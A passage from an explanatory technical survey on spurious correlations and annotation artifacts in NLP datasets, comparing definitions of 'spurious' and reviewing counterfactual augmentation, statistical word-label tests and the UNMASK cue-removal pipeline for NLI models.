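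For calculations, the format seems to matter more. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that models did better at choosing an answer than at writing a program to compute it, even after a correction for lucky guesses. A model given options can work backwards from them or eliminate implausible ones. Multiple choice can also hide mistakes in the answer key. When the researchers removed questions with defective keys, accuracy rose by 6 to 18 points for computed answers but only 2 to 6 for chosen ones.

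Test makers could also discourage guessing. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) suggests subtracting points for wrong answers while letting models abstain, or asking for a probability for each option. These methods would expose a model that guesses without confidence, but not one whose confidence in a cue is justified, so they can't replace better answer options.

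### Who is the president of the United States?

Some questions have a default answer that a reader can give without a passage. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, use the question "Who is the president of the U.S.?" Without further context, the best answer in 2022 was Joe Biden. In the context of 2019 it is Donald Trump, and in the context of the first season of *The West Wing* it is Josiah Bartlet. The default changed when Trump returned to office in January 2025.

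They argue that models should learn such defaults, because people leave much of the context unstated and expect others to fill it in. A model trained only on data in which every president was equally likely would have no sensible answer to a question that didn't specify which president it meant. But a model may also give the default when the passage contradicts it. To prevent this, the CNN dataset replaces names with anonymous markers, so that a model has to rely on the article instead of what it knows about the people in it.

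Both sides can be right about different tasks. A question asked without a passage requires knowledge of the world, but when the same question comes with a passage about *The West Wing*, "Joe Biden" is the wrong answer. The hard cases are those where the passage is vague or doesn't contain the answer. *Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (2023) describes a question about charities whose answer, "sick children", is obvious without the text. It is reasonable to answer it from world knowledge, but an examiner learns little about reading from that answer.

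Schwartz and Stanovsky's advice is not entirely consistent. They defend default answers as central to understanding language, but they also recommend that a model without enough context abstain or ask for clarification instead of assuming a default. As a compromise, the model could give the default answer and state its assumption, for example "Donald Trump, if you mean now". Whether it should answer this way or ask would then depend on how much harm a wrong assumption would do.

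### Two images for every question

Visual question answering has the same problem, with a picture in place of the passage. For example, a model may call green bananas yellow. To weaken the link between question and answer, VQA 2.0 pairs each image and question from an earlier dataset with a second image for which the same question has a different answer. A model that ignores the images must give the same answer to both, so it can be right on at most one of each pair.

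This is a good test of whether a model uses the image, because the question stays fixed while the image and the correct answer change. But it doesn't remove every default answer. Suppose the bananas are yellow in 90 of 100 original photographs. The new partners of those 90 must show bananas of another colour, while the other ten photographs could all get partners with yellow bananas. Yellow would then be the answer for 100 of the 200 images, and the other half would be split among green, brown and other colours, so a model without access to the image would still do best by answering yellow.

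Schwartz and Stanovsky object that pairing also discards useful knowledge. In the invented example, yellow bananas are now less common in the data than in reality, so a model trained on them might make worse guesses about a dark or blurred photograph. This is a problem if the model has no other source of knowledge. It matters less for a test set, which is meant to show whether the model uses a clear image. The test set can contain paired images while the training data keep realistic proportions.

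Elazar and colleagues paired questions with unrelated images, much as they paired hypotheses with unrelated premises. They checked 50 of these pairs from VQA 2.0 by hand and found that the answer should have changed in 92%. The exceptions may include questions that also suit a random photograph, such as one about the colour of somebody's shoes. Unrelated images take less work to find than matched ones, but they also make the test easier to pass, because a model could detect that a street scene is unrelated to a question about bananas and still answer "yellow" for every image of a banana, whatever its colour.

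### Why the causal graph is harder to draw

Veitch and colleagues write that it is "not obvious" how to extend their method to question answering. One difficulty is that their conditional signature requires many examples with the same correct label. This is easy with NLI's three labels, but SQuAD has so many possible answers that one such as "1688-1692" may be correct only once. Grouping the answers into dates, people and places would help, but answer type is one of the cues under test.

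Whether a cue counts as a shortcut or as evidence can also depend on how a dataset records the answer. If the label is the word "Prague", moving the sentence that contains it doesn't change the label. But many models of SQuAD's era predicted the answer's first and last positions in the passage, and moving the sentence changes those positions. In multiple choice, the label is a letter, which changes if someone reorders the options. A tester therefore has to decide whether the answer is a fact, a string of words or a location before asking what affects it.

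The direction of the causal arrows also varies across datasets. SQuAD's question writers read the passage first, so its wording could influence theirs, and they may have picked the answer before writing the question. A quiz question is written first, and someone later finds a passage to go with it. People who write multiple-choice tests usually know the right answer when they write the wrong ones, much as MNLI's workers knew the label before they wrote the hypothesis.

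Once the question and passage are fixed, a simpler graph is enough for many edits. With Q for the question, P for the passage or image, and C for context that nobody states, such as the current year,

answer = a(Q, P, C).

Changing "move to" to "leave" in the question Q changes the answer from Prague to Gospić. Adding a distractor to the passage P does not change the answer, provided the distractor is irrelevant. For the question about the president, P may be empty, and the answer then depends on the context C. That dependence does not appear in a dataset whose questions all come from one year, so a model trained on it could answer correctly every time until an election changes the president.

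## Do other definitions of "spurious" give the same verdicts?

The result of a counterfactual test depends on the tester's choice of edit and causal graph. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a definition of "spurious" that needs neither in *Competency Problems*. They argue that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious.

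Their argument rests on how words combine. A film review that contains "amazing" is usually favourable, but the reviewer may have written "not amazing" or meant the word sarcastically. A competent reader interprets the word in its context, so in a good test of understanding, the word alone should give no hint of the label. Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if every feature x and every label y satisfy

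p(y | x) = 1 / (number of labels).

In most of their analysis, the features are single words. Eisenstein calls the condition "uninformative input features" and points out that independence would be enough. The labels need not be equally common, as long as no single word changes their probabilities.

The condition applies to the data, so a model can still use any word. A model that labels every pair correctly has to use "not", but if the data meet the condition, it will predict contradiction equally often for pairs with and without "not". It would then satisfy the marginal signature, which the faultless model failed on the invented data with 60 negated hypotheses.

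### A slight bias in a large dataset

To explain why real datasets violate the condition, Gardner and colleagues imagine a person who draws examples from an ideal source in which positive and negative labels are equally common. Whenever a negative example contains a certain word, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. They don't think people write datasets this way, but they consider it a reasonable approximation of the result.

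Suppose the ideal source supplies 1,000 examples that contain the word, 500 with each label. The person keeps all the positive ones and 500(1 − r) of the negative ones, so the positive share is

p(y | x) = 500 / (500 + 500(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

The positive share is 0.5 when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. When r = 0.2, the person keeps 400 negative examples, so the positive share is 500/900, or 0.556.

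A z-statistic measures whether such a share could be due to chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where p̂ is the observed share, p₀ is the share expected without bias, and n is how often the word occurs. For p̂ = 0.556, p₀ = 0.5 and n = 1,000, z is about 3.5. If we had chosen the word in advance, this would be strong evidence of bias, because chance alone would produce such a value only about once in 4,500 tries. But SNLI contains about 28,000 different words, and among that many, about six would get this far by luck.

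Gardner and colleagues therefore use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate, here 0.01, by the number of words. This raises the threshold for z to about 4.96. A word with r = 0.2 reaches it after roughly 2,000 occurrences:

| Occurrences | Expected positive share | z | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.556 | 1.1 | No |
| 1,000 | 0.556 | 3.5 | No |
| 2,000 | 0.556 | 5.0 | Just |
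| 10,000 | 0.556 | 11.1 | Yes |

Gardner and colleagues write that realistic datasets deviate further from a competency problem as they grow. But under their formula, the bias stays the same size and only becomes easier to detect. A very common word can therefore fail the test even if it barely helps predict the label.

### What the test finds in SNLI

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI with p₀ = 1/3, because SNLI has three labels. They found very many words above the threshold, including many that a ranking by PMI would miss. The strongest signs of a neutral pair were "for" and "to". For entailment, "there" ranked first and "near" fifth. These words only slightly favour their labels but occur very often.

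The words "to" and "for" may come from phrases like "to help provide for her family", which explains why the bamboo seller works. SNLI's instructions give an example of an entailment that begins with "there".

"Nobody" is at the other extreme. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, count 2,381 training examples that contain it, 2,368 of them contradictions. With three labels, if the imagined person rejects both of the others at the same rate r, the expected share of contradictions is 1/(3 − 2r), so the counts for "nobody" imply a rejection rate of 99.7%.

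The milder associations also affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single words without context to ALBERT, a language model trained on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z with the 50 lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. They caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural. The model has learned to associate these words with labels, but it may not rely on them when it reads a whole sentence.

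Hiring more writers would reduce the problem only if their habits differ, because one person's tendency to avoid a word in contradictions may cancel out another's tendency to prefer it. Habits that everyone picks up from the same instructions would remain. MNLI had far fewer writers than SNLI, yet Serrano and colleagues found weaker associations between words and labels in MNLI. On average, a label's share among examples with a given word differed from its overall share by 0.022 in MNLI and 0.057 in SNLI. MNLI's more varied premises may matter more than the number of writers.

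### Pizza, sushi and "not"

Eisenstein compares this definition with the counterfactual one in a tiny artificial language. A probabilistic context-free grammar, which is a set of rules with a probability for each choice, generates the sentences. Each sentence has a food, a verb that is either plain ("is") or negated ("isn't"), and an adjective, as in "The pizza is delicious." The sentiment label depends only on the verb and the adjective.

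The first rule chooses a food and a sentiment together:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 | (1 − α)/4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 | (1 + α)/4 |

The number α lies between −1 and 1 and controls how much reviewers prefer pizza to sushi. At α = 0, the food does not predict the sentiment. At α = 0.6, the probability is 0.4 for a positive pizza sentence and 0.1 for a negative one, so 80% of pizza sentences are positive. "Pizza" then predicts the label, although replacing it with "sushi" in "The pizza is delicious" leaves the sentiment unchanged.

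Joshi and colleagues write that a word is uninformative if its PN and PS are both zero. "Pizza" is a counterexample, so their claim holds only if nothing else, such as the reviewers' taste, links the word to the label.

The second rule decides how to express the sentiment:

| Sentiment | Without negation | With negation |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | "is great", probability β₊ | "isn't disappointing", probability 1 − β₊ |
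| Negative | "is disappointing", probability β₋ | "isn't great", probability 1 − β₋ |

So β₊ is the share of positive sentences without a negation, and β₋ is the same share for negative sentences. Some invented values show what they do when positive and negative sentences are equally common:

| β₊ | β₋ | Chance of positive, given a negation | Chance of positive, given a positive adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
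| 0.9 | 0.6 | 20% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 50% | 90% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, β₊ = β₋, so negation is equally common in positive and negative sentences and doesn't help predict the label. In the third row, β₊ = 1 − β₋, so each adjective is equally common in both and doesn't help either. Negation and the adjectives are both uninformative only in the last row. But in every row, changing "isn't great" to "is great" reverses the sentiment, so a label can depend on a word that doesn't predict it on its own.

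Every word in the grammar is uninformative only if α = 0 and β₊ = β₋ = 0.5. Half of all sentences would then contain a negation, far more than in ordinary English. A larger grammar would add more conditions like these. Eisenstein concludes that violations are almost unavoidable, and that Gardner and colleagues attribute them too narrowly to biased annotators.

The word "favorite" supports this conclusion. Serrano and colleagues point out that SNLI's premises describe photographs, which reveal little about what people think. A caption can therefore rarely establish or rule out that something is somebody's favourite, so we would expect the word to appear mostly in neutral pairs, regardless of the writers' habits.

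Eisenstein worries most about correlations like the one with "pizza", because α may change sign among reviewers who prefer sushi. A correlation that comes from a word's direct effect should be safer, since it would break down only if the word changed its meaning. This is plausible for "pizza" as a sign that a review is about pizza, but the correlation between negation and sentiment can reverse without any word changing its meaning. With β₊ = 0.9 and β₋ = 0.6, a negated sentence has a 20% chance of being positive. If we swap the two values, the chance is 80%.

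### Can either definition single out negation?

Many researchers would like a model to associate sentiment with "great" and to treat "not" only as a word that reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein finds that neither definition supports this distinction. The label depends on both words, so neither word is spurious by the counterfactual test. By the other definition, both are spurious if both predict the label. A dataset's makers could make negation uninformative by selecting sentences so that β₊ = β₋, but they could just as well make the adjectives uninformative by selecting sentences so that β₊ = 1 − β₋.

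Considering many tasks together might give us a reason to single out negation. Eisenstein suggests that we may prefer each word to be directly informative about only a few labels. "Great" would then be a sign of sentiment, but "not" would not be a sign of any particular label, since it occurs in texts of every kind.

Eisenstein recommends that artifact removal focus on words that predict the label without affecting it. "Pizza" is such a word, and so is the opening "There" in the hypotheses that Mistral generated. "Not" isn't one if the text causes the label. Finding these words takes knowledge of the task, because you can't tell from counts alone what affects the label.

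### Too little balance or too much

If correlations with single words are spurious, an obvious remedy is to balance the data until none remain. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that this removes either too little or too much. They start with four training phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no word alone is informative. But a model can memorise the four word pairs without learning what the words mean. It would classify "not very good" as positive because that phrase contains "very good", and it would have no basis for classifying "good" on its own.

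The next step would be to balance pairs of words too. Schwartz and Stanovsky show the consequence using the exclusive-or function, which gives 1 if its two binary inputs differ and 0 if they match. Neither input alone predicts the result, but together they determine it. Balancing the pairs would mean adding every combination again with the opposite result, which would leave nothing to learn. The same happens in any dataset if we balance every combination of words up to the length of the longest text.

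This example is extreme because the pair is the entire input. In longer texts, a writer could balance "not good" without mislabelling anything, for example by adding "not good but superb". Balancing requires identical texts with opposite labels only when the combination is as long as the text. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a point in between at which no spurious correlations remain but a model can still learn the task, and whether anyone could find it.

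Their argument does expose a difficulty for Gardner and colleagues, who distrust single words because context can change what a word contributes. Context can also change what the phrase "very good" contributes. If that is enough to make a correlation spurious, there is no clear reason to distrust only single words, and Gardner and colleagues themselves call the choice of simple features "somewhat arbitrary".

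Serrano and colleagues tried to balance thousands of words at once. They weighted the training examples so that, for each word, the total weight of the examples containing it was as nearly equal as possible across labels. Besides SNLI and MNLI, they used QNLI (deciding whether a sentence answers a question) and QQP (deciding whether two questions are duplicates). The table gives the average deviation from balance for single words and for 200 randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words.

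| Dataset | Words before | Words after | Word pairs before | Word pairs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |
| MNLI | 0.022 | 0.084 | – | – |

In three datasets, reweighting made the words more balanced but the word pairs less balanced, and models trained on the reweighted data were still biased in most cases. In MNLI, where the words were the most balanced to begin with, reweighting made even the words less balanced.

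This could happen with the word "nobody" in SNLI, which appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other examples. Balancing the three labels among these examples would give the 13 two-thirds of the weight, so each would count, on average, about 364 times as much as a contradiction. Any unusual phrase in the 13 would then become strongly associated with their labels.

### A test of competence or a useful predictor?

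Gardner and colleagues have a good reply to some of these objections. They agree that "amazing" is useful for classifying ordinary film reviews accurately. But they want to test whether a machine understands how people express sentiment, and a machine could often guess the label from that word alone. Similarly, a teacher who makes half the statements in a true-or-false exam false does so to prevent a pupil who always answers "true" from passing, not because the teacher believes that half of all statements are false.

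If balanced data are used only for testing, it matters less that they differ from ordinary language and leave out useful defaults. But a model can still predict the test answers from word pairs.

Gardner and colleagues also claim more than this reply supports. They write that training data should "presumably" meet the condition too, and they apply it to every language understanding task. Serrano and colleagues adopt it only for NLI and duplicate questions, where they consider it relatively uncontroversial. Even in NLI, "The man is sleeping" contradicts most captions about active people, so dataset makers would have to choose captions or hypotheses carefully to make "sleeping" uninformative.

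Gardner and colleagues make their own exception for a grammatical task in which a program decides whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", "with forks" belongs to "ate", while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" belongs to "spaghetti". When the verb is "have" and the phrase begins with "of", the phrase almost always belongs to the noun. They don't count this strong correlation as an artifact, because English grammar nearly determines the answer. The exception is sensible, but it relies on knowing why the correlation exists, which their statistical test can't reveal.

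### What do researchers usually mean?

Schwartz and Stanovsky distinguish three definitions of a spurious correlation in language research. An "ingenuine" correlation exists for no good reason, and an "ungeneralizable" one doesn't hold in new contexts. The third, the "every-word" definition, comes from Gardner and colleagues. The first is attractive but subjective, since, as they note, some people might consider "not" a genuine sign of contradiction. The second requires deciding how often a correlation must fail in new contexts to count as spurious.

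Bell and Wang's review of 287 papers shows how common such grounds are across machine learning. The shares add up to more than 100% because some papers gave several grounds.

| Why the correlation is undesirable | Share of papers | What a researcher must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| It does not generalise | 44% | Which new data matter |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% | What exactly the task is |
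| It is harmful | 28% | Which harms to avoid |
| A human would not use it | 18% | Which people to imitate, and how they do the task |
| It is not causal | 4% | What affects what |

These grounds lead to different verdicts on "not", but they often agree. For example, Bell and Wang describe a model that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient. The token has nothing to do with lungs, its position differs between hospitals, no doctor would use it for a diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis could harm someone.

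A dataset by different writers offers some evidence on whether the cues generalise. *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to write new NLI pairs that imitated groups of MNLI examples. Crowdworkers labelled the pairs and revised a few. Under the z-test, "not" and "no" were correlated with labels in both datasets, but most of the other correlated words were different, and the new ones included "second" and "was". A hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on an equally large sample of MNLI. In both datasets, entailed hypotheses were closest in meaning to their premises.

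Negation and similarity therefore remained informative when the writer changed, while most other single words did not. A completely new dataset would provide stronger evidence, because GPT-3 worked from MNLI examples and may have copied their writers' habits.

### Verdicts on the three cues

The table below applies six definitions to the cues. Hypothesis-only cues have two columns because the word "sleeping" affects what a sentence means and an opening "There" usually doesn't. The table omits relevance because it depends on how a researcher defines the task, and harmfulness because it depends on how someone uses the model.

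All the verdicts assume that the premise and hypothesis describe the same people and things. An asterisk marks verdicts that depend on the causal graph. If the text causes the label, the cue is the wording itself. If the label comes first, as in Veitch and colleagues' treatment of MNLI, the cue is the writer's decision to express the label in a certain way. The opening "There" is the only cue that is spurious, or probably spurious, by every definition.

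| A cue is spurious if… | Negation | Lexical overlap | "Sleeping" | Opening "There" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| changing it leaves the correct label the same | Text first: no, since removing "not" changes most contradictions. Label first: yes, since the writer could contradict without it.* | Text first: unclear, since the result depends on the replacement words. Label first: yes, since the writer could use other words.* | Text first: no, since "awake" would often change the label. Label first: yes, since the writer could choose another activity.* | Yes: "Dogs are in a field" means the same as "There are dogs in a field" |
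| adding it does not always produce the label (1 − PS above zero) | Yes: it produces a contradiction only about half the time | Yes: swapping "doctor" and "actor" keeps the overlap but ends the entailment | Yes: some captions show people asleep | Yes: it has no effect on the label |
| it predicts the label on its own | Yes: "nobody" almost always goes with contradiction in SNLI | Yes, if overlap counts as a simple feature, though it is not a single word | Yes: 84% of its uses in SNLI are in contradictions | Yes: 99% of its uses by Mistral are in entailments |
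| the correlation has no good reason | Partly: both meaning and writers' habits contribute | Mostly no: restating part of a text usually preserves its truth | Partly: it is false of most captions, but writers also favour it | Yes: it probably comes from an example in the instructions |
| the correlation fails on new data | Partly: it persists in WANLI, but its strength varies with the writers | Partly: similarity still helps in WANLI, but overlap misleads models on HANS | Probably: it depends on captions about active people | Probably: other writers may see other examples |
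| a careful human reader would not use it | No: readers need it to understand the sentence | Yes: word order and structure take precedence | No: readers compare it with the premise | Yes: it adds nothing to the meaning |

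## What do editing and retraining experiments show?

Several of these verdicts depend on what would happen if somebody changed a pair, and researchers have paid people to make such changes. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, started from 2,500 SNLI pairs. Some workers kept the premise and wrote two new hypotheses, one for each of the other two labels. Others kept the hypothesis and wrote two new premises. Each revision had to fit its new label, make sense and change no more than necessary. Three other workers judged each new pair, and the researchers settled any disagreements.

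| Part revised | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis (premise: an older man with glasses) | "The man has no glasses" (contradiction) | "The man wears glasses" (entailment) |
| Hypothesis (premise: a woman washing dishes on a river bank) | "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping" (neutral) | The same without "while camping" (entailment) |
| Premise (hypothesis: "He is fishing") | A man stands on the bank of a river (neutral) | He stands there "with only a camera" (contradiction) |

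The first two revisions remove familiar cues, a negation and an added detail. The workers could have changed anything, so their choices are some evidence that these words affect the label. But an edit shows only one way to change a label, so a word that nobody edited may still affect it. When two workers in a parallel project revised the same film review, both edited, on average, only about a quarter of the places that either one edited.

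### Scores on the revised pairs

Kaushik and colleagues tested a small neural network given only the hypotheses and a BERT model given both premises and hypotheses. The table gives their accuracy in percent. Always choosing the most common label would score about 35%.

| Model sees | Training pairs | Original pairs | New premises | New hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis only | 500,000 original | 69.0 | 15.4 | 53.2 |
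| Hypothesis only | 8,300 original | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| Hypothesis only | 8,300 original and revised | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| Both texts | 500,000 original | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |
| Both texts | 8,300 original | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| Both texts | 8,300 original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |

The fall from 69.0% to 15.4% looks dramatic, but simple arithmetic predicts it. Each hypothesis appears with two new premises, one for each label other than the original. A hypothesis-only model gives the same answer both times. If that answer is the original label, it is wrong twice, and if it is another label, it is right once. Its expected accuracy is therefore

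(1 − 0.69) / 2 = 0.155.

If we include the original premise, any hypothesis-only model gets exactly one pair in three right, so new premises are a good test of whether a model uses the premise. BERT's 54.3% is far below its score on ordinary pairs but far above the roughly 15% it would get by ignoring the premise.

The new hypotheses don't have this property. The hypothesis-only model still got 53.2% of them right, probably because the people revising them were again writing to fit a label and repeated some of the same habits. Across both kinds of revision, the model scored 34.3%, which is close to chance only because it averages one score far below chance and another well above it.

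### Do revised pairs make better training data?

In principle, revision should weaken cues that don't affect the label. Workers who reversed the sentiment of a film review had no reason to change "horror" or "romantic", so these words appeared equally often with both labels in the combined original and revised reviews. Linear classifiers trained on the combined reviews no longer used these words to predict sentiment. When BERT was trained on 8,300 NLI pairs, including revised pairs raised its score by 20 points on new premises and lowered it by about four on ordinary pairs.

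That gain came on test pairs made in the same way as the training pairs. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested on MNLI instead. They trained RoBERTa on a combined set of 8,300 original and revised pairs, on ordinary SNLI samples of the same size, and on the 1,700 original pairs alone. Training on the combined set gave better results than training on the 1,700 originals, but no better than training on the larger ordinary samples. One possible reason is that the combined set is less varied, because a minimal edit repeats most of the text. It contained only 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with about 60,200 in the ordinary samples.

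However, MNLI is not an ideal test of whether a model has stopped using shortcuts. Many of SNLI's cues still work there because its writers also received a label before they wrote. Huang and colleagues ran a more relevant test by adding "and false is not true" to the end of every hypothesis, which introduces a negation without changing the label. The model trained on revised pairs did worse on this test than either of the others, including the one trained on only 1,700 pairs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the revisions strengthened the link between negation and contradiction.

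*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation for the disappointing results. Suppose the premise describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something", which turns an entailment into a contradiction. Only the verb distinguishes the two versions, so a model that learned from them alone would ignore "two" and fail when somebody changed it to "three".

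This can be put in one line. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let x be the value of any feature that the worker leaves alone. The revised example has the label −y and the same x, so across the two examples

y·x + (−y)·x = 0.

In revised data, unedited features have no correlation with the label, whether they are useless cues or real evidence. Joshi and He prove that, in a simplified linear model, training on revised data can give worse performance than training on the original data. When the useless cues are as strong as the real evidence, this happens if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the real signal, measured by squared strength.

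They then sorted the revised SNLI pairs by type of edit and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. The figures show percent accuracy on pairs made by each type of edit.

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed number words | Changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
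| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on inserted words lowered the model's score on negation changes by 14 points. Of the four training sets, ordinary SNLI prepared the model best for negation, even though it was unrevised. The revised data also contains few negation edits, 200 compared with 2,760 replaced phrases, so it gives a model few examples in which "not" determines the label.

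When Joshi and He mixed more types of edit without adding examples, accuracy on MNLI rose. This supports their explanation and suggests that the problem is what workers chose to edit rather than the idea of revising pairs. They also report that the revised NLI data strengthened the overlap and negation biases, which the revisions were meant to reduce.

### How UNMASK tests a model

*UNMASK* automates the opposite kind of edit, in which the cue goes and the label stays. Its procedure for NLI has six steps:

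1. The language model GPT-4o reads small batches of MNLI pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that is true or false of any pair. From 5,000 pairs, it proposed 625 patterns.
2. The pipeline repairs faulty code and merges near-duplicates, which left 172 patterns.
3. A statistical test keeps patterns that go with a label in two separate parts of the data. The ten with the best combination of strength, frequency and precision go forward.
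4. For each pattern, the pipeline checks whether the classifier under test predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different. All ten passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and a second language model labels the new pair without seeing the intended label. GPT-4o tries again if either check fails.
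6. The classifier processes both versions, and the pipeline records the change in its probability for the associated label:

Δp = p(label | rewritten pair) − p(label | original pair).

The study counts a cue as exploited if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant. The odds ratio in the table is how many times higher the odds of the label are when the cue is present.

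| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average Δp for BERT (points) | Confirmed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Both |
| Over half the words shared | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | −11.4 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Both |
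| "Never", "none" or similar in only one text | Contradiction | 5.6 | −8.6 | Both |
| "There", "is" or similar in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposed absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Neither |

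The test confirmed nine of the ten cues in BERT and six in RoBERTa. Three of the nine measure overlap and most of the others involve negation or absolute words, so they are not nine separate shortcuts. When a pair contained several cues, GPT-4o removed them together, so *UNMASK* treats each Δp as an upper limit on what one cue contributes.

The cue in the last row has the strongest association with a label but failed the test in both models, and the study concludes that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee that a model uses it. That is true in general, but this case is poor evidence for it. Only 27 rewritten pairs were available, and the study estimates that the test had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. BERT's average drop for this cue was also larger than its drop for two of the confirmed cues.

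### Could something else cause the drops?

The drops in the table may have occurred because rewriting changed the correct label of some pairs. A human reviewer checked 50 NLI pairs and found that five had changed. If one rewritten contradiction in ten has become neutral, a faultless model would lower its probability of contradiction by about 100 percentage points on that pair and not at all on the other nine, an average drop of about 10 points. Most of the drops are about that size.

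This probably overstates the problem. The reviewer counted borderline cases as failures, such as "never" becoming "rarely", and a more lenient judge would have passed all 50. RoBERTa's results also suggest that the rewrites preserved the labels. On the three cues confirmed only in BERT, the same rewritten pairs lowered BERT's probability by 7 to 10 points and RoBERTa's by less than 3. RoBERTa is the more accurate model, so if the labels had changed, its probability should have dropped too. The contrast between the models is therefore better evidence of a shortcut in BERT than any single drop.

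The largest drops in the table are for overlap, and they have another possible explanation. To remove shared words while preserving the entailment, GPT-4o has to replace them with paraphrases. A model that doesn't know all the synonyms will become less confident even if it never uses overlap as a cue. The edit may therefore make the pair harder as well as removing the cue.

The edits for negation often leave the negative meaning in place. In one example, the premise is that Nepal's Hindu and Buddhist temples may be pagodas, and the hypothesis contradicts it with "neither" and "no one". In GPT-4o's version, the temples "cannot" take this form because the style is "unknown". The pair passes the check because the list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot". The edit removed words familiar to BERT but kept the denial. BERT's lower confidence suggests that it partly relies on those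 particular words, which a careful reader would not do.

### Necessary or "logically independent"?

*UNMASK* describes overlap and negation as "logically independent of the inference relation". Joshi and colleagues call them necessary for the label. The two seem to contradict each other, but they rest on different edits:

| | Word intervention (Joshi and colleagues) | Label-preserving rewrite (UNMASK) |
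|---|---|---|
| What happens to the correct label | It may change, and the researchers record how often | The editor has to keep it the same |
| What the experiment measures | How far the label depends on the cue | How far a model depends on the cue |
| Result for negation | The label changed with an estimated probability of 0.8 | BERT's probability of contradiction fell by 7.9 points |
| Result for overlap | The label changed with an estimated probability of 0.7 | BERT's probability of entailment fell by 11 to 15 points |

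Both results for negation can be true, since "not" can determine whether two sentences conflict while BERT still reacts too strongly to the word itself. But the right-hand column can't show that the label doesn't depend on negation. GPT-4o's instructions forbid changing the label, so a successful edit preserves it however much it depends on the cue.

*UNMASK* applied the same procedure to film reviews, where its cues were words such as "superb" and "worst". Five cues in one dataset and eight in another appeared in enough reviews to test. BERT relied on none of them by this measure, and its average change was under one percentage point. The researchers expected this, because sentiment words are what the task measures. Yet the rewritten reviews also kept their labels, so by the reasoning applied to negation, "superb" would be logically independent of sentiment.

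The result means that BERT could still recognise a positive review after GPT-4o had expressed the praise differently. It doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment words. When Kaushik and colleagues had people reverse the sentiment of reviews, a BERT model trained on 19,000 ordinary reviews classified 88.3% of the reversed ones correctly, so its predictions did change when the opinion changed.

The test also does not reliably separate evidence from shortcuts. In a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity, the cue with the largest effect was a list of insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing it lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by 67 points. Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, just as "superb" is part of what makes a review positive, but here the measured reliance was strong. The test measures whether a model can recognise the label in different words,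 not whether the original words were legitimate evidence.

### Penalising dependence on negation

If a model relies too much on a cue, researchers can try to train the habit out of it. Veitch and colleagues did this for negation in MNLI by adding a penalty to BERT's training objective:

loss = prediction error + λ × difference in predictions with and without negation,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The difference is zero only if the model's predictions have the same distribution in both groups. To match the two signatures, the marginal version makes this comparison over the whole dataset and the conditional version makes it separately for each label.

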